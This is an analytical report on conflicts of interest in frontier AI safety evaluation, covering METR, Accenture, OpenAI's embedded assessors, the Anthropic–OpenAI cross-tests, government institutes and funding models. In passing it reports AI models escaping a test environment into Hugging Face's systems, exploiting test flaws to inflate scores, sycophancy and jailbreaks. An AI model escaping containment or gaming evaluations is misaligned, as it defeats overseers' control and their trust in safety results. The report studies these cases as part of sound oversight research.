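METR says its highest priority is for its assessments of companies to be accurate and impartial. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts "where possible" and to disclosing in its reports any that remain. METR kept the disclosure commitment when it reported the job talks, but the policy lets it decide for itself which conflicts it is possible to reduce. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

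METR does not appear to have published a direct reply to Gyges. Its general defence is that it refuses money from AI companies and has independent funding that lets it choose its own research. This answers the charge that Anthropic pays METR, but it does not address friendship or the fear of losing access.

In its account of the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR says that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

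This is the clearest direct evidence that relationships with developers have affected a frontier AI evaluation, and it comes from METR itself, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But it concerns four companies, and METR does not say that Anthropic was treated better than the others. METR also stands by its conclusions. Leaving out a weak and marginal claim can be good editing, but it is hard to know whether METR would also have left out an equally weak claim that was flattering.

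The companies could also leave the exercise silently before approving the use of any of their non-public information, so a company that disliked its private results could have dropped out of the public report. Nothing indicates that any company did, but readers would have difficulty finding out if one had. METR had gained independence in other respects. Under some earlier agreements, companies had to approve its reports, but the four participants in this exercise received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and could not block it.

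By not ranking Anthropic and OpenAI, METR protects its access to both, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether its closer relationship with Anthropic affects its judgments. A good way to look for favouritism would be to see whether METR judged Anthropic more gently than OpenAI on similar evidence. METR is in an unusually good position to supply the material for this test because it examines both companies.

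### What METR's critical findings prove

METR's defenders can point to public criticism of Anthropic that a completely captured evaluator would be unlikely to make. In May, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in a review that it recommended to readers over the updated one. In November, it challenged the company's account of its own warning threshold and said that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. METR has so far been able to criticise Anthropic in public and keep its access.

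METR may still criticise Anthropic less often or less severely than an evaluator without ties would. An evaluator who was slightly too trusting would still notice a miscounted survey answer. The bias that Moore and colleagues describe would be more likely to affect the overall judgment of risk, where the evidence is ambiguous. METR agreed with Anthropic on that judgment in all four of the reviews compared above.

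A finding can also sound critical without harming the company. Amodei had already said that AI's growing role in building its successors was one of his main concerns, and had called for the industry to slow down. METR's estimate supported that argument. It could also make Anthropic more attractive to customers and investors, since a company that improves its models twice as fast as before seems likely to stay ahead. The challenge about the warning threshold was less convenient for Anthropic, because it suggested that the company had been too slow to recognise a danger it had promised to watch for.

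Stronger evidence would come from a case in which METR's conclusion could delay a profitable release. If METR told Anthropic before launch that a model was too dangerous, published that judgment over the company's objections, and still had its access six months later, fear of exclusion would look like a much smaller problem. Shared assumptions could still bias METR's judgment. To test for that, Anthropic could give the unredacted evidence from the November assessment to a second team with different funders and no social ties to the company, and let that team make its own estimate before seeing METR's.

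## Case reports: paid, rival and government evaluators

METR does not charge Anthropic, but Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. In other recent arrangements, the evaluator has been a competitor or a government.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it will try to make models misbehave, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. If Anthropic's share, an average of at least $200 million a year, all went on staff at $400,000 each, it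 would pay for at least 500 people. That is probably more than all third-party safety evaluators together employed at the start of 2026.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks the money for this work should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but will provide it directly because neither source exists yet. Anthropic is frank about this, but the arrangement leaves the developer choosing and paying its own evaluator.

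The evaluation fee may be a smaller tie between Accenture and Anthropic than their consulting business. In December 2025 they formed a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and Anthropic said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on the model. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. An alarming finding about Claude could therefore cost Accenture sales to its own clients, even if Anthropic took the criticism well. If evaluation earned Accenture a profit of $20 million a year and Claude-related consulting earned $100 million, paying for the evaluation from a neutral fund would protect only a sixth of the total.

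Accenture also has reasons to be honest. Its revenue is roughly $70 billion a year, so it could easily afford to lose $200 million, and its government and banking clients would be angry if it concealed a danger. It made a similar deal with OpenAI a week before the Claude deal, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). Working with both companies gives it less reason to favour either, but it still profits when businesses feel safe buying AI. Arthur Andersen was also large and had a wide range of clients, but it collapsed after auditing Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) use that case as a warning in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*.

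Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on the test. Anthropic said in October that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture could survive without Anthropic, so it probably meets the financial part of this test. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published on the same day as the Accenture announcement, rules out other significant business between an evaluator and the company it evaluates, and Accenture appears to fail that test. The letter's test is better here because an evaluator can have a lot to lose without depending on the company.

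The case for Accenture is that it knows how businesses use AI, which a safety non-profit may not. For example, it might notice that a model behaves badly in a payroll system while other evaluators are looking for deception. Accenture doesn't appear to have published any findings about Claude yet, so the partnership is evidence of a conflict of interest but not of a biased result.

### OpenAI's four assessors

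OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Its rules for them cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, publication and disputes.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If they all work full-time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with 28 for METR's study of research speed at Anthropic. They will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. This includes checking whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes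 a shorter project, in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

These projects give less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes this criticism but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI says the pilot meets its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible.

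Short pilots also make the fear of losing access more immediate, because each assessor will soon need OpenAI's agreement to continue. Apollo has negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which is a useful safeguard. If OpenAI refuses to show Apollo something important, Apollo can at least tell readers that the assessment has a gap.

Apollo has other interests that could bias it in opposite directions. It worked with OpenAI on earlier research, including tests of training methods meant to stop models from scheming, so it may now be assessing models that its own advice helped to shape. It also offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, which gives it some commercial reason to find that hidden subversion is a serious problem. The two interests might partly cancel out, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

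Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, raises a different question because Anthropic invested in it. Anthropic reportedly contributed $1 million of the $50 million that Goodfire raised in April 2025. That stake is worth very little to Anthropic compared with its own business. OpenAI chose Goodfire after the investment had become public, so it would have knowingly accepted any risk that Goodfire was biased against it.

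The public has more reason to worry, because OpenAI's consent does not make a finding accurate. Goodfire might be harsh on OpenAI to please an investor, or lenient to win more work, and readers would not know which way to correct for the bias. Anthropic's stake may not be the most important one. Menlo Ventures, which led the 2025 investment, is also a large investor in Anthropic, and a checklist that covers only shares held by developers would miss that connection. Goodfire could address part of this concern by publishing the current size of Anthropic's stake and any information rights or board seats that came with it. One of the other assessors could also repeat some of Goodfire's tests.

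### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results simultaneously on 27 August. Each company switched off some of the safeguards external to its models for the tests. Neither paid the other for a favourable verdict, and each stood to gain if customers thought less of its competitor.

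Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It concluded that o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, were overall at least as well aligned as its own Claude models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, mainly because they were more willing to help simulated users with harmful projects. All the tested models from both companies except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

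OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were good at following a system's standing instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

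These reports do not look like attacks. Anthropic's main finding favoured its competitor, which makes the finding more credible. Anthropic also used Claude to probe and grade the models, so any same-family preference would probably have favoured Claude. But this was one cordial exercise, and each side knew the other was about to publish. It is weak evidence about how rivals would behave if a bad result could delay a launch.

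A rival can also introduce bias through the choice of what to reward. Suppose that, out of 100 difficult questions, a cautious model gets 20 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 70, while a bolder one gets 50 right, gets 40 wrong and declines 10. If a correct answer earns one point and a mistake costs c points, the scores are

20 − 10c for the cautious model and 50 − 40c for the bolder one

The bolder model wins if the penalty for a mistake is less than one point, and the cautious model wins if it is more. Both companies could honestly report the same answers and each declare its own model the winner by choosing different penalties. Agreeing on the scoring rule before the test would prevent this.

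Rivals could also become too lenient with each other. A company that expects its competitor to test its next model has reason not to embarrass that competitor now. Publishing at the same time prevents either side from softening its report in response to the other's, but the two could still have an unspoken understanding to be lenient.

Each company also knows its own models best and built its tests largely while looking for faults in them. The tests may therefore be better at finding those faults than the different faults of a rival's models. OpenAI acknowledged that differences in access and familiarity made exact comparisons unfair.

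Shared methods would limit some of these biases. If both companies ran the same tests on all the models, researchers could estimate how much each company favours its own, using the comparison they already use for AI judges. The 2025 exercise doesn't allow this because the two companies ran different tests. But if the tests were the same, both companies would miss whatever those tests didn't cover, and two frontier developers may neglect the same danger. Cross-testing is therefore a good way to find mistakes in a competitor's safety claims, but not in assumptions the whole industry shares.

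Cross-testing would also be hard to turn into embedded evaluation, since no developer wants a competitor's staff reading its training plans. Even ordinary access can become part of a dispute. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's wider access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the dispute was unrelated to the joint exercise.

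### Government testers and their political masters

Government institutes don't need a developer's fees, but they usually need its cooperation to test a model before release. They can also grow close to the developers whose models they test. Anthropic argues from its work with the British and American institutes that such partnerships are most effective when technical teams work closely together. The UK's AI Security Institute has also recruited senior scientists from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

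Ministers can decide what a government institute tests, who runs it, how much money it has and whether it publishes. An institute willing to criticise AI developers could therefore still avoid a finding that would embarrass its government.

The UK institute's change of name shows how government priorities can affect what gets tested. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and ended its work on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority. Ministers are entitled to set priorities, and security risks may deserve the institute's limited staff. But the decision ended the institute's work on bias without any developer needing to influence it.

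Governments also buy and promote AI. The UK institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Anthropic is working with that department to bring AI to public services. The department therefore wants to know whether Claude is dangerous but also hopes it will be useful. This is a plausible source of bias, though nothing indicates it has changed a test result.

The US centre has had more trouble. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Howard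 Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who oversees the centre, used the evaluation to warn against relying on foreign AI. The figures may be accurate, but the government clearly preferred a result that favoured the American models.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, states that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Its director was fired within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

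An earlier account differs slightly. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the news site The Information reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

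Critics told the Associated Press they worried that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said in a statement that President Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from science advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership.

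None of this establishes that anyone changed a finding. An informal reporting line is harder to assess than a formal one, however, because no document sets out what the White House may ask for. The halt in publication matters more for readers. Suppose 20% of a government's tests have alarming results, and it publishes 90% of the reassuring results but only 30% of the alarming ones. The chance that an unpublished test was alarming is then

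(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 64%

Readers who knew which tests had taken place could treat the centre's silence about a model as a warning. If the centre publishes nothing at all, readers can't infer anything about a particular model from that silence.

A law could require the centre to list every test and publish each result within a fixed time, with exceptions for dangerous details. It could also give the director a fixed term. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing. Government researchers crash cars and publish the data, so buyers can look up a car's result without having to trust the transport secretary.

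### What embedded evaluators should be able to do

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed proposal for embedded evaluators in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They treat familiarity with a developer's systems mainly as an advantage, because it helps evaluators follow up surprising results and investigate incidents quickly. In a three-week pilot in March 2026, for example, a single METR employee found several previously unknown weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents.

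Poor access can undo that advantage. In July and August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine some of the relevant data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

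Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and making the developer explain any refusal. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affected the conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body and, in time, the worst would go to a government. Government involvement would give evaluators an ally with legal power, but only if the government body were itself free to act.

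The letter from the AI Evaluator Forum makes similar demands. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter also says that embedded evaluators should complement wider public scrutiny, not replace it. These proposals agree partly because some of the same people are behind them. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, two of the ten or so researchers most involved, co-wrote *Embedded Assessments* and signed the letter. Alejandro Tlaie co-wrote both *Embedded Assessments* and the 2025 funding plan.

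Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods to stop evaluators from taking trade secrets to a competitor, whereas in auditing they are meant to protect the auditor's judgment. A contract that barred an evaluator from working for the developer's rivals, but not for the developer itself, would protect secrets but worsen the conflict of interest, because the developer would become the evaluator's most likely next employer in the industry.

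Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around developers' safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or refute. This would help with Cotra's complaint that companies make few claims an outsider can test. It would also let the developer decide which questions evaluators examine, unless they can add their own claims.

Industry guidance emphasizes sound methods more than who pays. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state exactly what claim a test supports and check for errors that could distort the result. In one of its examples, METR's test of GPT-5.4 first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours once reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test. In another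 example, a model's performance on a UK government hacking test rose by up to 59% when the model could process ten times as much text.

OpenAI is right that such choices can matter more than a modest bias. They also make it easier for a biased evaluator to skew the results, since many settings are defensible. OpenAI supplies guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks anyone evaluating the models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own programming tool. This should stop outsiders from underestimating a dangerous ability, but their methods then depend partly on the developer. The playbook doesn't cover payment or conflicts of interest.

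Developers also still decide when to use outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising them "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum points out that the field is young and has few third-party organisations, which supports some flexibility but equally supports spending money to enlarge the field.

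### Who else could pay

There are four main alternatives to having each developer choose and pay its own evaluator. They can be combined; for example, a regulator could assign evaluators who are paid from a levy.

| Arrangement | Source of the money | Who appoints the evaluator | New conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Voluntary payments by developers | The fund's managers | Pleasing the industry as a whole |
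| Levy | Compulsory payments by developers | A public body | Dependence on politicians and on the industry's growth |
| Insurer | Premiums paid by developers | The insurer | Ignoring harms the policy doesn't cover |
| Assignment by a regulator | Usually a fixed fee from the developer | The regulator, perhaps by lot | Political control of who is eligible |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each large AI company would give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, who would have to stop assessing a company after a set period. A developer could then no longer punish an assessor by withholding its next fee.

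But all the evaluators would depend on the same fund. Without it, an evaluator who upset one developer could look for work with another, but one who upset the fund's managers might lose all their evaluation income. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund by gathering its founding members and supplying the first money. If those companies also chose the managers, the managers might tolerate harsh reports on one company but not a finding that the whole industry was moving too fast. Contributors could also threaten to leave. A board with a majority from outside the industry, and payments committed for several years, would reduce both problems.

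In practice, the formula's charge on capital spending would also fall too heavily on the companies that own data centres, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power. Counting rented computing would be fairer.

A levy would make the payments compulsory, so companies could not withdraw. The United States already funds its audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, through a fee on listed companies. The SEC approves the board's budget and appoints its members. The fee did not keep the board out of politics, and its chair stepped down in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chair. A levy linked to AI spending would also raise less money if an evaluator's warnings slowed the industry. A fixed budget that the levy had to cover would avoid giving evaluators a financial stake in the industry's growth.

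Insurers have a more direct reason to want accurate evaluations, since they pay the claims. A developer would buy cover against harm from its models, and the insurer would hire an evaluator before setting the price. The developer could instead hire the evaluator itself and receive a discount, but it would again be choosing its own checker. Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. They trace these to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers.

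Boiler explosions were limited in size and happened often enough for insurers to learn from them. AI catastrophes may be neither. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, and a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 million of damage and a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected yearly costs are:

| Harm | Cost to the insurer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million accident | $5 million | $5 million |
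| $1 trillion catastrophe | $100,000 | $100 million |

It would make sense for the insurer to spend nearly all its evaluation budget on the smaller accident, although the catastrophe accounts for about 95% of the expected harm. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that the scale of AI risks makes insurance difficult, and call for clear liability laws. Such laws would give insurers customers, but a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the largest risks would still need a different evaluator.

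Having a regulator assign evaluators would most directly address a developer's power to choose its own. Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues list among current regulatory requirements, requires large frontier developers to have a third party audit their compliance with the law each year, but under the quoted wording, the developer hires the auditor. A regulator could instead draw an evaluator at random from an approved list and set the fee, as in the Gujarat experiment, where random assignment was one of several changes that together led auditors to report more honestly.

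Control of the approved list would then become the main way to influence evaluations. A government that wanted gentle evaluations could exclude the strictest organisations, and one that disliked a particular company could exclude the most lenient. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make this harder, but the small number of evaluators would remain a problem. If eight organisations qualified and three had ties to a developer, only five would be eligible for the draw. With a new draw for each quarterly report, each of the five would return about once every 15 months and would have to learn the developer's systems again. Assigning a team for a year or two at a time would let it acquire that knowledge without giving the developer a say in whether it stayed.
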